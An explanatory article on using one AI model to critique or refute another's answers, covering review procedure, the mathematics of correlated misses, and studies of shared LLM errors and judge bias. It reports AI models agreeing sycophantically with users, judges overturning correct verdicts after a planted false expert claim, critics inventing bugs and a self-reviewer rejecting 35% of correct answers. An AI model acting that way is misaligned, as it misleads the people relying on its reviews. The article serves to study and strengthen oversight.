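# Using one AI model to attack another's answers, and the failures that reviewer and model both miss

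## How one model is used to attack another model's answer

A large language model is an AI system that writes text or computer code in reply to a request. To help judge whether a reply is good, people can give it to a second model with instructions to prove it wrong. People have long reviewed each other's work in a similar way. Journals send papers to scientists who did not run the experiments, and software teams have programmers read their colleagues' code. Using models as reviewers is newer, and the practice is most widespread in programming.

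### What evaluating an answer involves

An evaluation needs a task with stated success criteria, an answer, and a grader. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sorts graders into programs, models and human experts. A program, such as one that runs tests on submitted code, is cheap and gives repeatable results, but a rigid test will fail a sound answer that takes an unexpected form. A model can grade open-ended answers, but its scores vary from run to run and people have to calibrate it. Human experts set the standard, but they are slow and expensive. The guide also proposes checking the task itself by whether two experts working independently would reach the same verdict.

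The target is the AI system being evaluated. The reviewer is the person or model that passes or rejects the target's answer. A judge is a model that scores or passes answers.

Suppose someone asks the target for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The target sorts the list and takes the middle item, which in the programming language Python comes to this:

```
def median(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[len(xs) // 2]
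```

The expression `len(xs) // 2` halves the length of the list and rounds down. Python numbers positions from 0, so for a list of three items the result is position 1, which is the second item. The human reviewer tests the code on 5, 1, 3, gets 3, and calls the code correct. When prompted to assess the code, the target also labels it correct.

Both are wrong, because a list with an even number of items has no middle item, and its median is usually defined as the average of the two nearest the middle. A model that hasn't seen the earlier conversation and is told to refute the code returns the list 1, 2, 3, 4 as a counterexample. The code gives 3, but the right answer is 2.5.

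Anyone can confirm this counterexample by running one line of code and doing one sum, without trusting either model. Once someone has run a counterexample and confirmed it, it is valid even if the critic that found it is usually wrong, whereas an approval is only as reliable as the reviewer who gives it.

The human reviewer accepted a wrong answer, which is called a false pass. The opposite mistake is a false alarm, where a reviewer reports a fault in a sound answer. For example, the critic would have raised a false alarm if it had objected that the code fails on 3, 1, 2 because the numbers are out of order, since the code sorts them first. The human reviewer's mistake was also a shared miss, because the reviewer and the target overlooked the same fault.

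### Why people ask models for help

In *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), OpenAI researchers trained models to write critiques of text summaries. One reason was their worry that models trained on human ratings would learn to produce answers that look good but contain errors people systematically miss. People who saw the critiques found 50% more flaws in model-written summaries than people who did not. When a summary contained a deliberately hidden flaw, critiques raised the share of people who spotted it from 27% to 45%.

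Two years later the company applied the idea to code. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained to find errors in ChatGPT's answers. One of its examples resembles the median function. ChatGPT had to write code that opens files only inside the directory "/safedir", and its code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that this check would also accept files in a neighbouring directory called "/safedir2". CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it reported fewer of those than it did alone.

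The other reason is that AI systems produce code faster than people can thoroughly check it, according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025). By October 2025, their automated reviewer at OpenAI was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day. They also argue that attacking code can take less effort than writing it. For example, a correct median function has to work on every list, so a reviewer can show that one is wrong by finding a single list where it fails.

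Finding a counterexample is not always easy. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) gave models subtly wrong programs and asked for an input that would make each one fail. The best reasoning models of the time could solve nearly half of the underlying problems, but they found counterexamples for a much smaller share of the programs.

### Critic and attacker

A critic looks for faults in an existing answer, while an attacker looks for inputs that make the target model fail. Attacking is a form of red-teaming, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. The report adds that AI red teams often look for inputs that induce undesirable behaviour. In automated red-teaming, models do this searching so that developers learn of failures before others do. Developers can train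 models specially for the job.

In the median example, an attacker would send the target many differently worded requests for statistical code and keep the ones that produced broken code. It might find that the target mishandles even-length lists whenever the request mentions speed. The critic starts with the function itself and finds that it returns 3 for 1, 2, 3, 4.

The critic and the attacker are easy to confuse because both produce inputs. The critic's list is an input to the code, and it exposes a bug in that one function. The attacker's input goes to the target model and exposes a behavior that may recur in answers nobody has seen yet. Repairing the function fixes the bug but does not change how the model behaves.

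### Two routes to empty agreement

Two matching verdicts count as only one piece of evidence if one party simply adopted the other's verdict, which either party can do.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the person it is talking to, even at the expense of truth. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) includes 2025 measurements of how often models agreed with a user's wrong belief when the user plainly stated an opinion. The average across seven model families was 63.7%, and the lowest rate was 46.6%. A human reviewer who writes "this looks right to me, do you agree?" is therefore likely to get agreement.

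Giving the model tools to check for itself does not fix this. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested judges that could run code and query databases. They added one false sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached a confident verdict. The sentence overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had got right without it. One judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then marked the work as a failure anyway. The two Claude judges mostly erred in this way, investigating and reaching the correct conclusion but then deferring to the supposed expert.

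The person may instead defer to the model. Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept a machine's verdict without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research that divides its effects into errors of commission, where people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, where they miss problems that the aid did not flag. A human reviewer makes an error of commission by approving the median code because a model approved it, and an error of omission by carefully examining everything the model flagged but never thinking of even-length lists.

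*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much GPT-4's suggestions influenced 410 annotators, who mostly labelled excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines. When annotators worked unaided, their majority labels overlapped with 40% of GPT-4's suggestions. When they saw the suggestions first, the overlap was 81–87%. The task was subjective, so the shift does not prove that the annotators became less accurate, but it does make their agreement useless as a check on GPT-4. GPT-4's average score on a common accuracy measure was 0.47 when judged against the unaided labels and 0.79 when judged against labels made after seeing its suggestions.

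Two reviewers can miss the same error without either kind of deference. Even if they never communicate, both may consider only odd-length lists. How often they miss the same error depends on their miss correlation, which is how strongly one reviewer's misses are associated with the other's.

### The procedure, step by step

The steps below come from company guides, university teaching, practitioners and some experiments. They are sensible practice, but experiments support some of them much better than others.

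1. Freeze the answer. Keep an exact copy of the answer and of the request, and let nobody change either while the critic works. UT Austin's *Models should verify each other*, a set of course slides from the University of Texas, has every round of review record the change, gives the reviewer read-only access and leaves all editing to the builder. Otherwise a finding may concern a version that no longer exists. The request matters as much as the code. Had it asked for the upper of the two middle values, 3 would be right.

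2. Record the human verdict before any model's verdict is in view. Studies that *Trusting the Tool* cites found that people over-rely less on an AI recommendation if they must decide before seeing it. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual text-labelling project, worked this way: annotators saw the model's output only after making their own initial judgement. A good record includes the reasons. "Correct; tried 5, 1, 3" shows afterwards that the human reviewer never tested an even-length list, while a verdict written down later cannot show whether the person missed the fault or deferred.

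3. Open a fresh context, preferably with a different model. A fresh context is a new session that has not seen the conversation or reasoning behind the answer. Anthropic's *best practices*, its guide to the programming tool Claude Code, has the reviewer see only the change and the criteria for judging it. The critic of the median function likewise needs to know what the function should compute, but it should not see the target's explanation of why the code works, or the human verdict. As UT Austin puts it in another set of slides, the new context is not automatically smarter, only independent.

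Reviewing an answer in a fresh session has a modest measured benefit. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this by planting errors and measuring how often review found them. Fresh-session review scored 28.6% on a measure that rewards finding real errors and penalises false alarms. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%.

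A different model may miss different errors and show less self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own or similar outputs above their merit. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) found that one fresh-session review by the same model plus one by a different model caught 56.7% of planted errors, against 42.7% for two by the same model. But the mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come as much from the outside model's ability as from its being different. A lightweight outside model scored no higher than the original model.

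4. Order a refutation, and demand evidence that someone else can check. "Review this carefully" leaves the critic free to return general approval. A practitioner's essay, *ask your ai to refute you not to review you* (2026), asks instead for a concrete counterexample, with the exact version, the input, the expected result and the observed one. For the median function that means the list 1, 2, 3, 4, the expected 2.5 and the actual 3. The prompt adds "Do not manufacture an objection if you cannot demonstrate one", and a critic that finds nothing must state what it examined and what remains untested.

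A prompt to refute an answer needs careful wording because it hints that the answer is wrong. Brown and colleagues found that telling a judge a fault was present swayed it far more than asking it to check for one. "Try to find a list on which this fails" is therefore safer than "this code is wrong; explain why". Experiments are needed to determine whether refutation prompts find more real faults than ordinary review.

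5. Check the evidence by test, source or proof. Running the function settles the median case. For a claim about a document, the check is to open the document. Sometimes a short proof goes further than the test: if a sorted list has an even number of items and $a \le b$ are the two in the middle, the code returns $b$, the median is $(a+b)/2$, and the error is $(b-a)/2$. The code therefore fails on every even-length list whose two middle items differ. It also gives the right answer on 1, 2, 2, 3, so a human reviewer who did think to try an even-length list could still have missed the fault.

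The same essay sorts findings into demonstrated, refuted within stated bounds, and unresolved. If someone can't reproduce a reported fault, it stays unresolved, because they may have checked the wrong version. In one run, the author's panel of AI reviewers produced 29 candidate defects, and checking confirmed five serious ones. If the builder and the critic still disagree after a fixed number of rounds, UT Austin sends the exact point of dispute to a human rather than treating the end of the rounds as approval.

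6. Log false passes and false alarms. A log that counts only the faults a critic found will flatter a critic that objects to everything. Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own answers caught errors at the highest rate of any arrangement tested, yet produced no significant gain in accuracy. It had also rejected 35% of the answers that were already correct. A reviewer from a different model family caught fewer errors and produced the only significant gain.

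   Trębacz and colleagues express the trade-off as the expected value of reporting a finding:

   $$pS - V - (1-p)F$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the finding is correct, $S$ the loss that catching a real fault prevents, $V$ the effort of having a person check the finding, and $F$ the damage a false alarm does. The median counterexample scores well on this formula because checking it takes seconds. A vague warning that the function "may mishandle edge cases" could take an hour to check, even if it is true. False passes are harder to log, since nobody knows of them until something else reveals them. Planted errors help because a reviewer who approves a batch of otherwise sound code containing the faulty median function has produced a false pass that the log can count.

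## Theory of why two reviewers can agree and both be wrong

A second reviewer prevents a false pass only by catching an error that the first reviewer missed. How often that happens depends on each reviewer's miss rate (the share of errors it overlooks) and on how strongly their misses are correlated. Much of the theory dates from the 1980s, when engineers were deciding how far aircraft and nuclear reactors could rely on several separately written versions of the same program.

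### The chance that both miss an error

For an error picked at random from a batch of answers, let $X_1$ equal 1 if reviewer 1 misses it and 0 otherwise, and define $X_2$ the same way for reviewer 2. The averages of $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$. The product $X_1X_2$ equals 1 only when both reviewers miss the error, so its average is the joint miss rate.

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here means the joint miss rate minus $m_1m_2$. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation $\rho$. A quantity that equals 1 with probability $m$ and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, so rearranging gives

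$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) applies the same identity to two known programs that may fail on the same input.

Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of errors. The product is 4% and the square root is 16%, so the joint miss rate is 4% if $\rho$ is 0, 12% if it is 0.5 and 20% if it is 1. In these three cases, the second reviewer misses 20%, 60% and 100% of the errors that the first missed.

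Deference can produce such a correlation. If the second reviewer copies the first one's verdict half the time and otherwise works independently with the same 20% miss rate, the joint miss rate is half of 20% plus half of 4%, or 12%, the same as for a correlation of 0.5.

A low correlation between two reviewers' misses doesn't always mean the second reviewer helps. The errors both miss can't outnumber those the better one misses, so when their miss rates differ, $\rho$ can't reach 1. With miss rates of 10% and 40%, its highest possible value is about 0.41. At that value, the weaker reviewer catches none of the errors the stronger one misses.

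### From missed errors to wrong verdicts

People who rely on review usually want to know how likely an answer is to be wrong after it passes. Suppose 30% of answers are wrong and reviewers always pass correct ones. Out of 1,000 answers, a single reviewer that misses 20% of wrong answers passes all 700 correct answers and 60 of the 300 wrong ones, so 60 of the 760 passed answers, or 7.9%, are wrong. The table compares this with requiring an answer to pass both reviewers.

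| Review | Joint miss rate | Wrong answers passed | Chance that a passed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | – | 60 | 7.9% |
| Two, $\rho = 0$ | 4% | 12 | 1.7% |
| Two, $\rho = 0.5$ | 12% | 36 | 4.9% |
| Two, $\rho = 1$ | 20% | 60 | 7.9% |

Suppose a share $w$ of answers is wrong, and both reviewers miss a wrong answer with probability $j$. If they approve every correct answer, the chance that an answer they both approve is wrong is $wj/(wj + 1 - w)$. When each reviewer misses a fifth of wrong answers, a second approval cuts the risk to about a fifth of its level after the first if their misses are independent, but only to about three fifths if their misses have a correlation of 0.5.

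Real reviewers also reject some sound answers, and a pair raises fewer of these false alarms when the reviewers' mistakes are correlated. If each reviewer rejects 10% of sound answers, the pair rejects 19% of them when the mistakes are independent, but only 10% when both reject the same ones. A pair with very different habits therefore tends to catch more errors but also to raise more false alarms.

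### Errors that are hard for everyone

Reviewers' misses can be correlated even if the reviewers never communicate. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why for N-version programming, in which several teams write a program to the same specification, all the versions run on the same input, and a majority vote decides the output. Its proponents hoped that separately written versions would fail independently.

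Their model starts with a population of programmers. For each input $x$, let $\theta(x)$ be the share of that population whose program would fail on $x$. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$, so on any one input their failures are independent. Over all inputs, the joint failure rate is the average of $\theta^2$, and an average of squares equals the square of the average plus the variance:

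$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if practically every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, programs picked at random will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, no matter how separately their programmers work.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition, each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another, with probability 0.6. If someone picks one of the two conditions at random and then tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time, not 25%. Seeing one coin land tails makes the second condition more likely, which makes tails more likely for the other coin. In the same way, one program's failure suggests that the input was hard.

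Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) applied the argument to fault detection in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. Faults replace inputs, and $\theta$ becomes the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer misses a particular fault. Suppose reviewers always catch half of the faults and have a 40% chance of missing each of the others. The average miss rate is 20%, so two reviewers would both miss 4% of faults if their misses were independent. The actual joint rate is half of $0.4^2$, or 8%, and the variance of $\theta$ accounts for the extra four percentage points. The correlation between their misses is 0.04/0.16, or 0.25, even though neither reviewer influenced the other.

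The next table shows how much the spread of difficulty matters when the average miss rate stays at 20%.

| How difficult the errors are | One reviewer misses | Two both miss | Three all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss every error 20% of the time | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |
| Reviewers never miss half, and miss the rest 40% of the time | 20% | 8% | 3.2% |
| Reviewers never miss four fifths, and always miss the rest | 20% | 20% | 20% |

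This limits what a fresh context can do. It helps to prevent deference, but the error stays as hard to notice as it was.

Even good reviewers can fail on the same inputs as the model far more often than they would if their failures were independent. The excess depends on how much difficulty varies across inputs, not on its average, and when failures are rare, it can be much larger than the product of the two failure rates. In a small invented example from the 2001 survey by Littlewood and colleagues, a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If two such programs failed independently, they would both fail on 0.0034% of inputs. In the example they both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as many.

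Majority voting can also make reviewers more likely to pass an error. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 60% chance of missing a certain error. One reviewer passes it 60% of the time, but a majority of three passes it 65% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as the panel grows. If a single objection were enough to reject, three reviewers would pass the error only 22% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee similarly found that when more than half of a population of programs fails on an input, a larger voting group is more likely to produce a wrong output.

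### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested independence directly. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification, which the researchers had corrected after an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

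Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared 241 output values per case with those of a reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the least reliable succeeded on 99% of cases. At these failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 cases if their failures had been independent. They actually did so on 1,255 cases, a result 100 standard deviations from what independence predicts. On two of those cases, eight programs failed at once.

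Some shared faults resemble the one in the median function. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student handled only one of these cases. One affected program failed 231 times because of this and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Shared background at one university doesn't explain such overlaps, because the preliminary analysis found every shared fault at both universities.

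The experiment rules out independent failures in these programs but does not establish why they failed together. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. They also suggested that compilers and tests may remove one-off faults more readily than shared ones, leaving a higher proportion of shared faults. They doubted that the specification was the cause. The programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

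Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Two or more of the 48 programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which is often different.

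A second opinion can still help when failures are correlated. According to the 2001 survey, groups of three voting programs in Knight and Leveson's data were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups were worse than some single programs. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. These gains can still be much smaller than they would be if failures were independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) puts them at less than half that size for programs from twelve models.

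### Reviewers with opposite weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assume that everyone finds the same things difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. They considered programs that teams develop by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. For reviewers using methods A and B, the joint miss rate becomes

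$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose half of the errors are in arithmetic and half are misquotations. Reviewer A misses 30% of the arithmetic errors and 10% of the misquotations, and reviewer B does the reverse. Each misses 20% of all errors, but only 3% are missed by both, compared with 4% expected under independence and 5% for two reviewers like A.

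Littlewood and colleagues illustrated the point with an earlier experiment on railway signalling software. Researchers trained some computer science students to check code by reading it and others to test it by running it. The students then examined two programs, each with eight planted faults drawn from those found at signalling contractors. Results from 27 checkers and 36 testers showed clearly different weaknesses. Checkers missed 70% of the faults in code dealing with train routes, while testers missed 29%. Of the other faults, checkers missed 33% and testers 55%.

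From these results, the researchers calculated what share of the faults different pairs would miss:

| | Two checkers | Two testers | One of each | One of each, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 23.5% | 28.2% | 19.9% | 19.4% |
| Program 2 | 25.3% | 32.9% | 17.9% | 21.7% |

On program 2, the mixed pair does better than independence would predict. On program 1 it does slightly worse, but it still beats both uniform pairs. The numbers cover only sixteen faults, and they come from individual results rather than from pairs who reviewed the same code.

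The same paper proves a more general result. If two reviews by method A would leave a program as unreliable as two by method B, then one of each leaves it more reliable, provided that the methods find different faults difficult. A mixed pair can do worse than two reviews by the stronger method when the methods differ in strength. If A misses 10% of every kind of error and B misses 50%, two reviews by A leave 1% of errors and a mixed pair leaves 5%. Such a difference could explain why Song's mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by the strongest outside model.

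It is unclear how often real methods have opposite weaknesses. According to the 2001 survey, Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in data from an experiment with deliberately seeded errors. The survey describes the negative case as rather contrived and finds no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project.

### Why agreement statistics do not reveal shared misses

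One argument for writing two versions of a program was that it would make testing easier. Engineers could run both versions on huge numbers of cases and treat the output as correct wherever the two agreed, without working out the right answer themselves. Knight and Leveson objected that this relies on the two versions not containing the same faults. Treating agreement between reviewers as evidence of accuracy relies on a similar assumption.

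Suppose two reviewers each examine 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. Both flag the same 5 wrong answers and pass the other 95. They agree on every answer, but both miss 15 of the 20 wrong ones.

Cohen's kappa, a widely used measure of agreement, does not help. It corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected if each reviewer flagged the same share of answers at random. Each reviewer flags 5% of the answers, so $p_e = 0.05^2 + 0.95^2 = 0.905$. Since $p_o = 1$, kappa is also 1, its highest possible value. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it still counts shared mistakes as agreement.

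Another pair of reviewers might each flag 10 of the 20 wrong answers, with no overlap. If an answer must pass both reviewers, this pair stops every error, even though their agreement looks very poor.

| | Both flag the same 5 | Each flags a different 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 100% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 1 | −0.11 |
| Errors that pass | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

No other agreement statistic would solve the problem, because the verdicts provide only four counts: answers flagged by both reviewers, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither. The last group contains both the shared misses and the sound answers. The first pair would have produced the same verdicts if only 5 answers had been wrong and both reviewers had been perfect. Telling these situations apart requires knowing which answers are wrong or assuming something about how the reviewers' misses are related.

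### Measuring misses with planted errors

Planting errors supplies that knowledge. Suppose someone adds 50 known errors to a batch of otherwise sound answers, and each reviewer misses 10 of them, including 6 that both miss. Each reviewer misses 20% and both miss 12%, so the correlation between their misses is 0.5, without assuming anything about independence. This estimate is rough because, with only 50 planted errors, a 95% confidence interval for the joint miss rate runs from roughly 5% to 24%.

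Planting more errors makes the measured joint miss rate more precise, but it does not correct the bias that arises when planted errors differ from natural ones. In the earlier case, reviewers catch every error in the easy half and miss 40% of those in the hard half, so the true joint miss rate is 8%. Planting only easy errors would give a measured rate of 0%, and planting only hard ones would give 16%, however many were planted.

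Choosing realistic errors to plant is hard. Taking them from past work, as the railway researchers did, is better than inventing them, but such a collection leaves out the errors that everyone overlooked. Knight and Leveson also suggest that ordinary testing removes one-off faults first. If so, a higher proportion of natural errors than of planted ones would be shared misses. A low joint miss rate on planted errors is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, unless the planted errors were deliberately difficult.

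### Estimating misses from overlap

Capture-recapture needs no planted errors. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later check what share of a new catch is marked. According to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, the method was first used in software inspection in 1992. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* describes using it to estimate how many faults remain, which helps decide whether a document needs another inspection.

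Suppose one reviewer finds 12 faults, another finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 8 of the first reviewer's 12, or two thirds. If the second reviewer found two thirds of all the faults, and that came to 10, there must be 15. In symbols, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the numbers found and $b$ for the number on both lists,

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1n_2}{b} = \frac{12 \times 10}{8} = 15$$

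The two lists contain 14 different faults, so the estimate implies that both reviewers missed one.

The weak step is the assumption that the second reviewer does as well on all faults as on those the first reviewer found. If some faults are easier for everyone, the first reviewer's list contains too many easy ones. The second reviewer's success on that list is then too flattering, and the estimated total is too low. The same thing follows from the algebra. Let $N$ be the true number of faults, $d_1$ and $d_2$ the shares that each reviewer finds, and $c$ the covariance of their misses, which is also the covariance of their finds. The expected overlap is $N(d_1d_2 + c)$, so the estimate comes out at about

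$$\hat N \approx N\,\frac{d_1d_2}{d_1d_2 + c}$$

This is below $N$ whenever $c$ is positive. If the reviewers have opposite weaknesses, $c$ is negative and the estimate is too high.

The same three counts of 12, 10 and 8 fit very different situations:

| True number of faults | Missed by both | Miss correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 6 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 16 | 0.58 |

The method fails for the pair with perfect kappa. Both reviewers found the same 5 errors, so the estimate is 5 errors in total with none remaining, when 15 actually remain.

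False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If the first reviewer's list also contained three imaginary faults, the estimate would rise from 15 to nearly 19, so someone has to confirm the findings before counting them. Someone also has to decide when two differently worded reports describe the same fault.

*Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* (2006) notes that the usual capture-recapture models assume, for simplicity, that inspectors are independent. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were substantially too low. That rules out using these models with the most common arrangement for evaluating AI answers, one human reviewer and one AI model.

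Larger panels help because they give some indication of how much harder some faults are to find than others. If only one of five reviewers noticed certain faults, there are probably others that none of them noticed. But a fault that every reviewer is certain to miss doesn't affect the overlap between their findings, however many reviewers there are.

We can combine the two methods. If planted errors suggest a miss correlation of about 0.4, the counts of 12, 10 and 8 imply roughly 20 faults instead of 15, and six shared misses instead of one. This correction depends on how closely the planted errors resemble natural ones. If the planted errors were easier to catch, the true number of faults is probably higher still.

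## Experiments on whether models make and miss the same errors

The formula for joint misses requires a miss correlation, which can only be measured by experiment. Most of the experiments use benchmarks, which are sets of questions with an answer key. Researchers need the key to tell when two models are both wrong, because two models that agree could also both be right.

### Agreement on wrong answers

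In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards: 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from Hugging Face, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm. For every pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. Overall agreement would have been misleading, because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right.

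Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that both answer wrongly would pick the same option a third of the time if they chose at random. The average pair did so 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the random rate is 12.7% and the average was 42.3%. One pair on Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

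They then estimated how this agreement varies with the features of a pair. The table gives the differences in percentage points, and its last row is the sum of three of their estimates.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | – |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

On Helm, how much two models agree on their errors depends far more on their accuracy than on whether the same company made them. Two strong models from different companies agree on their errors more than two average models from the same company do. This is a problem when choosing a reviewer, because people tend to pick a strong model, and it may share the errors of a strong model it reviews.

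Kim and colleagues also used individual models as judges, counting an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions, and the target is right on 60%, all of which the judge also gets right. Both are then wrong on 20%. If they choose the same wrong option on 60% of those, the judge accepts wrong answers on 12% of all questions, and the target's accuracy appears to be 72%. The judge underrates a target more accurate than itself, because it rejects correct answers that differ from its own. The researchers found both effects, and the inflation was especially large for models from the judge's own company.

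### Similarity adjusted for accuracy

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared models using chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). This measure uses the probability that a model assigns to each option, not just the option it ranks highest.

The calculation starts with a single question. For each option $o$, multiply the probability $p_1(o)$ from one model by the probability $p_2(o)$ from the other, then add up the products. The sum is the chance that the two would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Averaging over all the questions in a set $D$ gives the observed agreement:

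$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

Next comes the agreement to expect from two unrelated models of the same accuracy. Let $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and spread the remainder evenly over the wrong ones. With $n$ options per question,

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1}$$

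If the number of options varies, the average of $1/(n-1)$ takes the place of the fraction. The last step is the same as in Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A value of 0 means the models agree as often as unrelated models with the same accuracies would, and 1 is the maximum. Suppose two models agree on 80% of four-option questions. If each is right half the time, the expected agreement is 33% and $\kappa_p$ is 0.70. If each is right 80% of the time, the expected agreement is 65% and $\kappa_p$ is only 0.42. An older measure, error consistency, counts two different wrong answers as agreement. CAPA counts them as disagreement, which is more useful for studying review because two different wrong answers would at least alert someone to a problem.

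Goel and colleagues tested whether judges favour similar models, using 8,707 questions that can be asked with or without multiple-choice options. They computed similarity from the multiple-choice answers. Nine judges then marked 39 models' free-text answers as right or wrong, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers as right for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model from the same family, and 67% for Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on the multiple-choice versions and Llama scored 51%.

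The correlation between a judge's scores and its similarity to the models it scored averaged 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because more accurate models earn higher scores and also tend to be more similar to capable judges. Controlling for accuracy left correlations of 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. Squaring those correlations shows that similarity accounts for 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy doesn't explain.

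Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, but it can arise without any favouritism. A judge without an answer key can rely only on its own knowledge. If it has learned the same wrong fact as the target, it will pass the wrong answer even if it cannot tell which model wrote it. Hiding the author's identity would therefore not prevent such false passes.

### Tempting options and faulty answer keys

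Both studies calculate chance agreement as if all wrong options were equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true. Suppose one wrong option draws 70% of all wrong answers and the other two draw 15% each. When two models both err, independently of each other, they will then pick the same wrong option 53.5% of the time, not 33%, and Helm's average of 60% looks much less striking.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allow for this in a comparison of 38 models. For each pair, they use the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If the pair's error rates are $p_i$ and $p_j$ and this rate of coincidence is $\bar h$, they expect the two to share a wrong answer on

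$$\frac{p_ip_j}{p_i+p_j-p_ip_j}\,\bar h$$

of the occasions when at least one of them is wrong. The fraction is the chance that both are wrong on such an occasion. Only agreement above this level counts as a similarity peculiar to the pair.

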